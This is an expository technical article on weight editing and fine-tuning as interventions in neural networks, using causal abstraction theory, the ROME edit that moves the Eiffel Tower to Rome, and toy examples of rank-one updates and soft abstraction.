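# Weight edits and fine-tuning as mechanism-replacing interventions in neural networks

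## Neural networks as causal models, and what an abstraction claims

Model editing changes a trained neural network's weights so that it answers one question differently and, ideally, answers everything else as before. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which usually changes many more weights and gives less control over which behaviours change. Both matter to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computation inside a network in terms people can follow, because a correct description should imply something about what happens when someone alters that computation.

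The best-known edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact in a language model by changing a single weight matrix. In the example on the paper's project page, a small change to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, makes it place the tower in Rome across a range of contexts. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports more mixed results. The edited model writes that the tower stands across from St Peter's Basilica. But given a prompt that does not name the tower, it talks about the Colosseum, as an unedited model would, and under some prompts about Paris it still places the tower in Paris. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the same move from Paris to Rome as its running example.

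This edit may have overwritten one entry in something like a table of facts held by the network, or it may have left the table intact and added something that overrides it on certain prompts. Both descriptions predict the answer "Rome". To choose between them, we need to define what it means for a network to have a table and what counts as replacing an entry in it. The theory of causal abstraction provides the first definition and most of what we need for the second.

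### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It keeps a vector for each token position $i$, and each layer $l$ adds two terms to that vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The running sum $h_i$ is the residual stream. The term $a_i$ comes from attention, which reads the residual stream at positions 1 to $i$ and so carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. The term $m_i$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

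$$u_i = \gamma\big(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad k_i = \sigma\big(W_{fc}^{(l)} u_i\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}^{(l)} k_i$$

Here $\gamma$ normalises the incoming vector, $W_{fc}$ maps the normalised vector $u_i$ onto the layer's hidden neurons, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result $k_i$ back into the residual stream. The matrix names follow Meng and colleagues, whose method edits $W_{proj}$. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the final position.

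Each layer has its own $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$, which it applies at every position of every prompt. An activation such as $m_5$ belongs to one position in one run, so setting it by hand replaces a single vector once. Changing $W_{proj}$ changes the function that produces this activation at every position, in every later run.

### A network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory without probability, because a neural network's forward computation is deterministic. A causal model has a set of variables, a range of values for each variable, and for each variable $X$ a mechanism $F_X$, the function that computes the value of $X$ from the values of the variables. The mechanisms also determine the causal arrows. $Y$ is a direct cause of $X$ if, for some setting of the other variables, changing $Y$ changes the output of $F_X$. A solution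 assigns values to the variables so that every mechanism is satisfied at once, and $\mathrm{Solve}(M)$ is the set of solutions of a model $M$. When no chain of causes leads from a variable back to itself, the model has exactly one solution.

A transformer fits this definition exactly. Its variables are the token embeddings, the vectors $a$, $m$ and $h$ at each layer and position, and the output. Its mechanisms are the equations above, and solving the model means running the network. The weights are constants inside the mechanisms, so changing $W_{proj}$ changes the mechanism $F_{m_i}$ but not the set of variables. Feeding in a prompt is an intervention, because it overwrites the default constants that the definition assigns to the input variables.

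Researchers can observe and set every variable in a neural network exactly, which they cannot do with an economy or the weather. The difficulty is finding a description of the network that is short enough to understand and still true of its mechanisms.

### Hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals

An intervention changes some mechanisms of a model and leaves the others alone. Geiger and colleagues illustrate possible interventions with a two-variable model. The variable $X$ is a digit from 0 to 9 and defaults to 0. The variable $Y$ has the mechanism $Y = [X > 5]$, so it is true when $X$ exceeds 5 and false otherwise.

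A hard intervention fixes $Y$ to a constant, such as True. This removes the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, since $Y$ no longer depends on anything. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function. If that function is $[X \le 5]$, for example, $Y$ still depends on $X$, but in a new way. An interventional takes the old mechanism as input and returns a new one. Negation, for example, replaces $F_Y$ with "not $F_Y$", whatever $F_Y$ is.

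| Operation on Y | Mechanism afterwards | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 7 | Effect of a second application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [X > 5] | False | True | – |
| Hard: fix to True | True | True | True | none |
| Soft: replace | [X ≤ 5] | True | False | none |
| Interventional: negate | [X ≤ 5] | True | False | restores [X > 5] |

At $X = 0$ all three operations turn False into True, so an observer who tested only that input could not tell them apart. Someone who asks an edited language model where the Eiffel Tower is and gets the answer "Rome" is in the same position. Testing $X = 7$ distinguishes the hard intervention from the other two. The soft intervention and the interventional produce the same model here and differ only in how they specify the new mechanism. If the original mechanism had been $[X > 7]$, the soft intervention would still have given $[X \le 5]$, while the interventional,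 which negates the original mechanism, would have given $[X \le 7]$.

The classes are nested. A hard intervention is a soft intervention whose function is constant, and a soft intervention is an interventional that ignores the mechanism it receives. Interventionals are too general a class to build a theory on, because they include every possible way of turning one model into another with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider only families that compose as hard interventions do, which they call intervention algebras. In such a family, the order of operations on different targets doesn't matter, and the later of two operations on the same target overrides the earlier one. Negation fails the second requirement because negating twice restores the original instead of giving the same result as negating once.

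Some interventionals act like hard interventions even though they depend on the old mechanism. Suppose variables hold whole numbers, and an operation sets the tens digit to 4 but keeps the other digits that the mechanism computes. A second operation on the tens digit overrides the first, and an operation on the hundreds digit does not interfere with it. Together, such operations act just like hard interventions on a model that has one variable per digit. In the same way, we can intervene on one part of a vector and let the network compute the rest.

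### Alignment and abstraction

We write $L$ for the network, the low-level model, and $H$ for the proposed description, the high-level model. An alignment assigns each variable of $H$ a group of variables of $L$. The groups do not overlap, and a leftover group contains the variables of $L$ that $H$ leaves out. Each high-level variable also has a map that translates the values of its group into values of the variable, for instance from a vector of activations to "True".

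Put together, these maps give a function $\tau$ from states of the whole network to states of $H$. They give a second function as well, the intervention map $\omega$. If someone sets all the neurons aligned with $X$ to particular values, $\omega$ sends that intervention to the one which sets $X$ to the translated value. $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ under the alignment when, for every intervention $i$ in the domain of $\omega$,

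$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the network after the intervention. In words, one can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or one can translate the intervention and run the high-level model under it, and the two routes have to end in the same high-level state.

Researchers can check the condition in full when the case is small enough. Geiger and colleagues hand-coded the weights of a network for a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The high-level model computes whether the left pair matches ($Y_1$), whether the right pair matches ($Y_2$), and whether those two results agree. The alignment assigns four neurons of the first hidden layer to $Y_1$ and the other four to $Y_2$. With three shapes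 there are 81 inputs, and the domain of $\omega$ includes 531,441 interventions that fix $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ together, as well as smaller interventions. Code published with the paper confirms that the equation holds. A language model has too many possible prompts to enumerate, so researchers test a sample.

An abstraction in this sense requires much more than agreement on outputs, because it also covers intermediate variables, including combinations of their values that no ordinary input would produce. It applies only to interventions in the domain of $\omega$. In nearly all published tests, these interventions only set activations. Replacing $W_{proj}$ is not among them, so a verified abstraction implies nothing about the edited network. Extending it to that network requires defining where $\omega$ maps the weight change and then checking the equation again.

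The translation maps also cover only some activations. For input and output variables, the researcher knows the map in advance. For an intermediate variable, researchers usually build the map by running the network on an input, recording the activations in the aligned group, and pairing them with the value the high-level variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but $H$ gives the variable different values for those inputs, the abstraction fails. The map is undefined for activations that no input produces, which becomes a practical problem once an edit makes the network produce activations it never produced before.

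### Interchange interventions and graded abstraction

To set activations to values that do have a translation, researchers usually take them from another run. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $x + y$ at some location and then adds $z$. The test is to run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and partway through replace the activations at that location with those from a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the location holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the network and the high-level model agree for every pair of base and source inputs, both at this location and at the one assigned to $z$, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

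The interchange intervention is a causal test that shows whether anything downstream uses the information about $z$ at a given location. In probing, a researcher instead trains a separate classifier to read a quantity off the activations. A probe might well find traces of $z$ at the first location even if nothing downstream uses them there.

Trained networks seldom pass this test perfectly. In the main case study of the 2021 paper, a classifier built on the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy on a logically complex inference task but matched the high-level model only in part. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the base and source inputs are identical in every intervention, IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

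IIA is one instance of approximate abstraction. In the definition given by Geiger and colleagues (2025), the researcher chooses a measure of how close two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. For IIA, the measure is whether the outputs are identical and the statistic is the mean; other work uses the worst case instead of the mean. These choices matter when the question is about a single fact. A uniform draw of sources from a table of 10,000 facts would pick the edited one about once in 10,000 tries, so the mean would look the same whether or not the edit had gone wrong.

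So far each high-level variable has had its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a very small network to show how this can mislead. The network computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. It rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs True when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. It gets all four cases right. Suppose we align $h_1$ with p and $h_2$ with q, and take (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source. Swapping in p from the source should give True. But in the network $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is −0.26 and the output is False. If we instead rotate the hidden pair back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and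 1.28, so the expression equals 0.08 and the output is True. The abstraction does hold, but p and q each correspond to a combination of both neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such coordinates by training a rotation matrix over the activations at a chosen site, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen. The researcher reserves some of the rotated coordinates for a high-level variable. For each pair of base and source, DAS rotates both sets of activations, overwrites the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference between the network's output and the high-level model's answer to the same swap. After training, the reserved coordinates span the subspace aligned with the variable. The 2023 paper calls the swap a soft intervention. In the later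 paper's terms it is an interventional, because the untouched coordinates still come from the old mechanism.

On networks trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the high-level model with two equality variables, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival high-level model, in which the network stores only the first object, stayed near chance (0.5). In a BERT model trained on entailment between sentences, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with perfect IIA for the variable "this word entails that one". But the subspace split almost perfectly into one part that encoded the first word and another that encoded the second. It apparently stored the two words rather than the relation, which the network could compute later. This matters for research on facts, because a high IIA for a variable does not by itself show that the network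 has computed the variable at that point. An oversized random network can also push IIA above chance.

### A table of facts as the high-level model

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The matching high-level model has four variables: a subject $S$, a relation $R$, an attribute $A$ and an answer $O$. The mechanism of $A$ looks up a table $T$, and the mechanism of $O$ puts the attribute into words:

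$$A = T[S, R], \qquad O = \mathrm{name}(A)$$

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the activations aligned with $A$ must come after the subject, because $A$ depends on both subject and relation, and no position can attend to a later one. Meng and colleagues conjecture that middle-layer MLPs return stored properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. The MLP output at "Tower" cannot depend on the relation, as *But is it really in Rome* also observes. At most it can hold the tower's whole row of the table, from which later attention picks out the location. $A$ could instead align with, for example, the residual stream at the final token. A more detailed high-level model would have an extra variable for the row. The four-variable model leaves it out, as the theory permits, so a change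 in how the network computes the row appears as a change to the mechanism of $A$.

With this model in place, "replacing one entry" has an exact meaning. The mechanism of $A$ changes to

$$F'_A(s, r) = \begin{cases} \text{Rome} & \text{if } (s, r) = (\text{Eiffel Tower}, \text{city}) \\ T[s, r] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the mechanism of $O$ stays as it was. This is a soft intervention on $A$. The hard intervention that fixes $A$ to Rome would be a disaster, since the model would then give "Rome" as the answer to every question about every subject. One can also write the replacement as an interventional that takes whatever table is there and overwrites one cell. Overwrites of different cells commute and a later overwrite of the same cell wins, so they form an intervention algebra for the same reason that setting single digits does.

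After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still ignores the tower when the prompt does not name it. Under the definition, this is what we should see if exactly one entry had changed. A question that starts from Rome has a different subject, so the model reads a different cell, which the edit was not supposed to touch. Meng and colleagues describe their edits as directional and count the reverse statement as a separate fact. By human standards the behaviour is still a failure, because a person who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can also name a tower in Rome.

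*But is it really in Rome* reports another observation that is harder to reconcile with the table. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, participants in a hackathon gave the model a prompt that mentioned the Louvre in one sentence and began the next with where Barack Obama is from. The model continued with "Rome". A clean replacement of the cell for the Louvre's location would have left the cell for Obama's origin unchanged. In that prompt the edit behaved more like a hard intervention on $A$, triggered by the mere presence of the Louvre's name.

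Other cases depend on how $\tau$ maps the input variables, which the table does not specify. The same post describes an edit that changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model answered "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. This is evidence against the claim that the edit replaced a table entry only if the alignment maps the name and the description to the same subject. Researchers have to fix that mapping before running the test, because otherwise they could dismiss almost any unexpected answer by saying that the prompt corresponded to a different cell.

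## How a weight change acts on a network's mechanisms

We can work out exactly what an edit does to the network itself before asking whether it replaces an entry in a table of facts. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show most of it. Let

$$y = Wx, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The entries of $W$ are constants inside these two mechanisms, just as 5 is a constant inside $[X > 5]$. Now suppose someone changes the top row from (2, 0) to (3, −1). The mechanism of $y_1$ becomes $3x_1 - x_2$, and the mechanism of $y_2$ stays as it was. For the input (3, 1), $y_1$ rises from 6 to 8. For (2, 2) it stays at 4, and for (1, 3) it falls from 2 to 0.

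A researcher could also get 8 on the first input by setting $y_1$ to 8 by hand, but doing that on every run would give 8 for every input. The weight change doesn't fix $y_1$ at any value. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) uses network weights to explain why the theory has to go beyond hard interventions, because increasing a deep learning model's weights alters its mechanisms without fixing any representation.

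The one exception is a new top row of (0, 0), which is a hard intervention because it makes $y_1$ equal 0 for every input. If the layer has a bias term (a constant that it adds to its output), weight surgery can fix $y_1$ at any number and so build a clamped unit into the network.

### Weights as constants or as variables

The causal description of an edit depends on whether the weights count as variables. For example, the MLP output is $m = Wk$, where $W$ is short for $W_{proj}$.

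If the weights are not variables, the mechanism of $m$ is the function $F_m(k) = Wk$. Changing $W$ to $W'$ is a soft intervention on $m$, because it replaces this function with $F'_m(k) = W'k$, which still depends on $k$.

If we treat the weights as a variable, the model has an extra variable $\mathbf{W}$ with no causes and the default value $W$. The mechanism of $m$ then has two inputs, $F_m(k, \mathbf{W}) = \mathbf{W}k$. The edit fixes $\mathbf{W}$ to $W'$, which is a hard intervention on $\mathbf{W}$, and does not change the mechanism of $m$.

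Substituting $W'$ for $\mathbf{W}$ in the larger model yields the equations of the smaller one, so the two descriptions give the same activations for every prompt, even when a researcher sets some activations by hand. An interchange intervention in the edited network therefore has the same outcome under both. Geiger and colleagues use a similar construction in a proof about soft interventions. For each variable whose mechanism someone might replace, they introduce a new variable whose possible values are the replacement functions. Replacing the mechanism then amounts to setting the new variable to a constant. A weight variable is a restricted version of this new variable, because its values correspond only to functions that matrix multiplication can produce.

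*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also turns the parameters of mechanisms into variables, though its purpose is to identify agents from causal experiments. In its example, a mouse on a row of three squares chooses to go left or right. The mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The paper treats these probabilities and the mouse's decision rule as "mechanism variables". Picking the mouse up and moving it changes its position in one round, whereas changing the ice changes how its position is determined in every round. Editing a weight is like changing the ice, because it changes how activations are computed on every prompt, while setting an activation changes its value on only one.

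In the mouse example, the mechanism variables also influence one another. If the cheese is usually on the left and the mouse can learn this, its decision rule changes. Weights in a frozen network don't affect one another's values, so editing one matrix leaves the others unchanged. But if training continues after the edit, gradient descent may adjust the other matrices in response, and the result is no longer an intervention on a single weight variable.

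Treating weights as constants is usually more convenient for testing an abstraction, because the edited network then has the same variables as the original and the old alignment at least covers them. If weights are treated as variables, the alignment must also account for $\mathbf{W}$.

### Parametric interventions

Philosophers of science described interventions that replace mechanisms well before anyone edited language models. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, represent an intervention as an extra on/off variable in the causal graph, with a single arrow into its target. When a structural intervention is on, it removes the arrows from the target's other causes and alone determines how the target behaves. A parametric intervention keeps those arrows but changes how the target depends on its causes.

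In their income example, assigning people incomes at random would be structural, since education and family background would no longer affect what people earn. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year would be parametric, because income would still depend on education and background. The change to the top row of $W$ is also parametric, because $y_1$ still depends on $x_1$, with a coefficient of 3 instead of 2.

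Parametric interventions differ slightly from soft interventions and interventionals. Soft interventions include constant functions, which parametric ones exclude, so setting the top row to zero is soft but not parametric. A parametric intervention need not use the old mechanism. Replacing $W$ with an unrelated matrix is parametric, provided the output still depends on the same inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite parametric interventions as earlier work on new mechanisms that depend on old ones. In the income example, the new mechanism does depend on the old one, since the new income is the old income plus a fixed sum, but the definition doesn't require this.

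Eberhardt and Scheines also point out that a parametric intervention doesn't remove correlations that arise from a common cause, because it leaves the target's causes connected. Transformers have many common causes. For example, the residual stream entering a layer determines the MLP output $m$ and also passes directly to later layers. After a weight edit, $m$ still varies with that stream, so it may correlate with the model's answer across prompts even if no later layer uses it. To find out whether later layers use $m$, a researcher still has to set it directly, in the edited network as in the original one.

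### Overwriting a matrix and adding to it

Overwriting the top row of $W$ with (3, −1) has the same effect as adding (1, −1) to it when the row starts as (2, 0). The two operations give different results when they are repeated, or when they are applied to a second network whose top row is (5, 0).

| Operation on the top row | First network, once | First network, twice | Second network, once |
|---|---|---|---|
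| Overwrite with (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Add (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (4, −2) | (6, −1) |

Overwriting a mechanism is a soft intervention, since it installs a given function regardless of what was there before. Adding a matrix $\Delta W$ is an interventional, meaning that the new mechanism depends on the old one, because it turns $F_m(k)$ into $F_m(k) + \Delta W k$. This matters when someone computes an update on one version of a model and adds it to another. Both versions receive the same term, but they end up with different mechanisms because they started with different ones.

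Whether a family of edits forms an intervention algebra also depends on this distinction. Geiger and colleagues write $x \circ y$ for performing $x$ first and then $y$. Such an algebra has two laws: $x \circ y = y \circ x$ when $x$ and $y$ set different variables (commutativity), and $x \circ y = y$ when they set the same variable (left-annihilativity). Together, the laws reduce any sequence of interventions to the last setting of each variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that replacing the mechanisms of individual variables obeys the same laws, so soft interventions also form an intervention algebra. Overwriting matrices does too, because the network contains only the last version of each matrix.

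Adding fixed updates satisfies the first law, because updates to different matrices commute. Updates to the same matrix also commute, unlike overwrites. The updates have to be fixed in advance, because the order can matter if a method computes its second update by running the network that already contains the first. Adding updates violates the second law. Adding $\Delta W_1$ and then $\Delta W_2$ to one matrix gives $W + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2$, but the law requires $W + \Delta W_2$. Similarly, performing the same addition twice gives $W + 2\Delta W$ rather than $W + \Delta W$.

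Additive updates have the advantage of being reversible. Subtracting $\Delta W_1$ removes the first update exactly, up to rounding, even if someone has added a dozen others since. After an overwrite, the old matrix is lost unless someone kept a copy.

The operation "add $\Delta W$ to whatever is there" is a problem for the theory of abstraction, because Geiger and colleagues require the interventions that $\omega$ maps to form an intervention algebra, and this operation does not belong to one. The problem is easy to avoid for a single edit to a known network by describing the edit as overwriting $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. That is a soft intervention with the same result, and $\omega$ can have it in its domain. For a series of edits, each description has to include everything added so far.

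An added term can also make the second law hold again if the term depends on the current matrix. For example, adding $W' - W$, where $W$ is the network's current matrix, is the same as overwriting $W$ with $W'$. Whether edits to single facts obey the two laws therefore depends on how the editing method computes the term it adds.

### The footprint of a low-rank update

Knowing that an edit adds something to a matrix doesn't tell us which inputs it affects. For a rank-one edit we can read this off directly. Let $\Delta W = uv^\top$, where $u$ is a column vector with one entry per output and $v^\top$ is a row vector with one entry per input. (This $u$ is fixed, unlike the normalised vector $u_i$ inside the MLP.) Then for every input $x$,

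$$(W + uv^\top)x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

The layer's output can move only along $u$. How far it moves, and which way, depends on the dot product $v \cdot x$. When $v \cdot x = 0$, the output doesn't change. The change to the top row in the example above has this form, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. The dot products for the three inputs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are 2, 0 and −2, which are the changes in $y_1$.

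A rank-one edit leaves the output unchanged for inputs with $v \cdot x = 0$. These inputs form a $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, but an arbitrary input almost never satisfies the condition exactly. If $v$ has length 1 and $x$ points in a random direction, $v \cdot x$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of $x$. With 10,000 input dimensions this is 1%, so the edit slightly changes the output for nearly every input. Real activations also don't point in random directions. If they share a large common component and $v$ overlaps with it, the edit shifts the output by a similar amount on every prompt.

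The edit has no threshold either. An input with half the dot product gets half the shift, and one with a negative dot product gets a shift in the opposite direction. A rank-one edit therefore cannot by itself implement the rule "if the input is about the Eiffel Tower, add $u$; otherwise add nothing". It can approximate that rule only if inputs about other subjects are already nearly orthogonal to $v$ when they reach the matrix. A nonlinear function earlier in the network, such as the $\sigma$ that produces the input to $W_{proj}$, may help separate the two kinds of input.

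This describes only the direct output of the edited matrix. If someone edits $W_{fc}$ instead, the shift along $u$ passes through $\sigma$, which acts on each neuron separately and can change the shift's direction or remove it. A ReLU, for example, outputs zero for every negative input, so a neuron whose input is negative both before and after the edit outputs zero both times.

An update of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such products:

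$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j v_j^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (v_j \cdot x)\,u_j$$

If the $u_j$ are linearly independent, and the $v_j$ are as well, the update can shift the output in any direction in the $r$-dimensional space that the $u_j$ span. The output stays the same only for inputs orthogonal to every $v_j$, which form a space of $d - r$ dimensions. For a random input, the part in the span of the $v_j$ is about $\sqrt{r/d}$ times as long as the whole input, or 10% at $d = 10{,}000$ and $r = 100$. Many different sets of $u_j$ and $v_j$ add up to the same $\Delta W$, so the individual pairs have no meaning of their own, but all of these sets span the same two spaces.

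The rank therefore limits how many independent input directions an update can respond to, but not the size of the response. LoRA sets this limit before training. The combined rank of several rank-one edits to one matrix can equal the number of edits, so the set of inputs that no edit affects shrinks as edits accumulate. Replacing $W$ with an unrelated matrix $W'$ is equivalent to adding $W' - W$, which usually has full rank. When it does, and the matrix has at least as many outputs as inputs, only the zero input keeps the same output.

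### One matrix, many variables

The example so far has had a single input vector per run, whereas a transformer applies $W_{proj}$ at every position. "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" contains nine words, so the edited layer has at least nine MLP outputs, each with its own variable $m_i$ in the causal model. Adding $uv^\top$ to the matrix changes all their mechanisms in the same way:

$$m_i' = m_i + (v \cdot k_i)\,u$$

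To change what the network computes only at "Tower", an editor needs a $v$ whose dot product with $k_i$ is large at that position and close to zero at every other position, in this prompt and in all others. A change to the stored matrix can distinguish positions only through differences between their vectors $k_i$.

Editing a shared weight matrix doesn't fit well with definitions that require one target per intervention. Eberhardt and Scheines, for example, require an intervention to be a direct cause of its target and of no other variable. Such an edit is a large-scale version of what they call a "fat-hand" intervention, which acts on two variables in a correlated way. They note that their results on causal discovery do not hold in general for fat-hand interventions.

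If we treat the weights as constants, we can describe a weight change as a soft intervention on all of $m_1, \dots, m_n$ that installs the same function at each position. If we treat them as a variable $\mathbf{W}$, it has an arrow to every $m_i$, which departs from Kenton and colleagues' definition, where each ordinary variable has its own mechanism variable. Giving each position a separate copy of the matrix would satisfy the definition, but it would also allow interventions on a single copy, which no edit to the real network can carry out. Treating the outputs at all positions as one large variable avoids this problem.

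Although an edit to $W_{proj}$ involves many variables, a researcher can record every $k_i$ in the original network and calculate exactly how the edited layer's outputs will change. Each $k_i$ depends on the residual stream from the layer below and on attention in the same layer, and neither of these depends on the output of $W_{proj}$ in that layer. For a given prompt, the edited matrix therefore receives the same inputs as before.

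This stops being true in later layers, where attention carries the changes from one position to others. Any edited weights in those layers therefore receive inputs that differ from the ones recorded in the original network. It also stops being true once the model generates text, because an altered token becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

### Whether a weight change can add a causal arrow

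The example layer computed $y_1 = 2x_1$ before the change to its top row, so $x_2$ had no effect on $y_1$. After the change, it computed $y_1 = 3x_1 - x_2$. The edit therefore added an arrow from $x_2$ to $y_1$, and the definitions differ on whether a soft intervention may add an arrow.

Massidda and colleagues place two constraints on soft interventions. First, the new function must have the same domain and codomain as the old one. Replacing a matrix with another of the same shape satisfies this constraint. Second, the new function may depend only on variables that were already causes of the target. Geiger and colleagues drop the second constraint and let the new function depend on any variable in the model. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) also defines interventions so that the new mechanism can have new direct causes.

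The permissive definition allows operations that can create loops and leave a model with no solution. Geiger and colleagues give an example that starts with a model in which $Y = [X > 5]$. One operation negates the mechanism of $Y$ and also makes $X$ depend on $Y$, so that $X$ is 6 if $Y$ is true and 0 if it is false. If $Y$ is true, $X$ is 6, which makes $Y$ false. If $Y$ is false, $X$ is 0, which makes $Y$ true.

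Weight changes in a transformer cannot cause this. Each matrix multiplies a vector that the network has already computed, so any new arrow points to a later step of the computation. A weight change also cannot create an arrow from a later token to an earlier one, because the causal mask, which blocks attention to later tokens, is not a weight.

A weight edit adds a new arrow between neurons when it changes a weight from exactly zero to a nonzero value. In an ordinary trained matrix, few weights are exactly zero, so nearly every input neuron is already a cause of every output neuron, and an edit only changes the strength of the connection. Edits are more likely to add arrows in pruned networks, where many weights have been set to zero, and in hand-coded networks that use zeros to keep two computations separate. A low-rank update to such a matrix can easily fill in the zeros, because $uv^\top$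 has a nonzero entry wherever the corresponding entries of $u$ and $v$ are both nonzero. Restoring a component whose weights were all zero also adds arrows, as does adding a connection that the original architecture didn't have.

Whether an edit adds an arrow also depends on what we count as a variable. If the variables are the whole vectors $x$ and $y$, the example edit adds none, since $y$ already depended on $x$. It also adds none if we describe the input by its sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and its difference $t = x_1 - x_2$, because it changes $y_1$ from $s + t$ to $s + 2t$, which depends on the same two variables. Methods such as DAS choose new coordinates like these, so an edit can satisfy the constraint set by Massidda and colleagues in one description of a network and violate it in another.

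## When a weight change has a counterpart in the high-level model

Changing a weight matrix always replaces mechanisms of the network, but not always a mechanism of the high-level model. The high-level model ignores most differences between activations, and an edit can make some of those differences matter.

A toy network, invented here for illustration, shows how. Its input $X$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A second variable $M$ can be any number, and its mechanism copies the input, so $M = X$. The high-level model has a true/false variable for each of them, $Y_X$ and $Y_M$, and $\tau$ translates a value of $X$ or $M$ to True if it is at least 2 and to False otherwise. In the original network, $Y_M = Y_X$. Now consider four edits to the mechanism of $M$:

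| New mechanism | M when X = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Y_M when X = 0, 1, 2, 3 | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = X + 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | False, False, True, True | no change |
| M = 3 − X | 3, 2, 1, 0 | True, True, False, False | Y_M = not Y_X |
| M = X + 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | True, True, True, True | Y_M = True |
| M = X + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | False, True, True, True | none exists |

The last edit fails because of the inputs 0 and 1. Both translate to $Y_X$ = False, but the edited network sends them to 1 and 2, which translate to False and True. A high-level mechanism for $Y_M$ receives only the value of $Y_X$, so it must return the same answer for both inputs, which is wrong for one of them. Adding 0.5 or 2 has a counterpart even though adding 1 does not, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it has one.

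### Soft abstraction and the formula for the counterpart

The abstraction condition for hard interventions compares the two models after each has run to the end. Massidda and colleagues found that this comparison is too weak once the high-level model admits soft interventions, and they replaced it with one that checks a single step at a time. Let $F^i(x, e)$ be the result of applying every mechanism of the network once, after the intervention $i$, to internal values $x$ and inputs $e$. The values in $x$ can be any combination, including combinations that no run of the network produces. Let $G^{\omega(i)}$ be the same operation in the high-level model after the corresponding intervention. The high-level model is a soft abstraction of the network if, for every admissible $i$, every $x$ and every $e$,

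$$\tau\big(F^i(x, e)\big) = G^{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x), \tau_U(e)\big)$$

where $\tau_U$ translates the inputs. The definition also requires that the values which the intervention allows in the network translate to exactly the values which its counterpart allows in the high-level model.

When this holds, $\omega$ is unique, and Massidda and colleagues prove that it has an explicit form. If $\Pi(Y)$ is the group of network variables aligned with $Y$, the new high-level mechanism of $Y$ is

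$$g_Y(y, u) = \tau_Y\Big(F^i_{\Pi(Y)}\big(\tau^{-1}(y), \tau_U^{-1}(u)\big)\Big)$$

We evaluate it by picking a network state that translates to the high-level values $y$ and $u$, applying the group's edited mechanisms to that state, and translating the result back to the high level. For the edit $M = 3 - X$ and the value $Y_X$ = False, we can pick $X = 0$, which gives $M = 3$, or $X = 1$, which gives $M = 2$. Both results translate to True. Since several states usually translate to the same value, $\tau^{-1}$ is not a true inverse, and the theorem covers any choice among them.

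This freedom of choice gives us a test for whether a counterpart exists. For any two network states $x$ and $x'$ and the edited mechanisms $F^i$,

$$\tau(x) = \tau(x') \quad \text{must imply} \quad \tau_Y\big(F^i_{\Pi(Y)}(x)\big) = \tau_Y\big(F^i_{\Pi(Y)}(x')\big)$$

An edit has a counterpart only if states with the same high-level value before the step still have the same high-level value after it. This follows from the proof of the theorem. Conversely, if every pair of states meets this condition, the formula gives the same $g_Y$ whichever state we pick, and this function satisfies the equation for $Y$.

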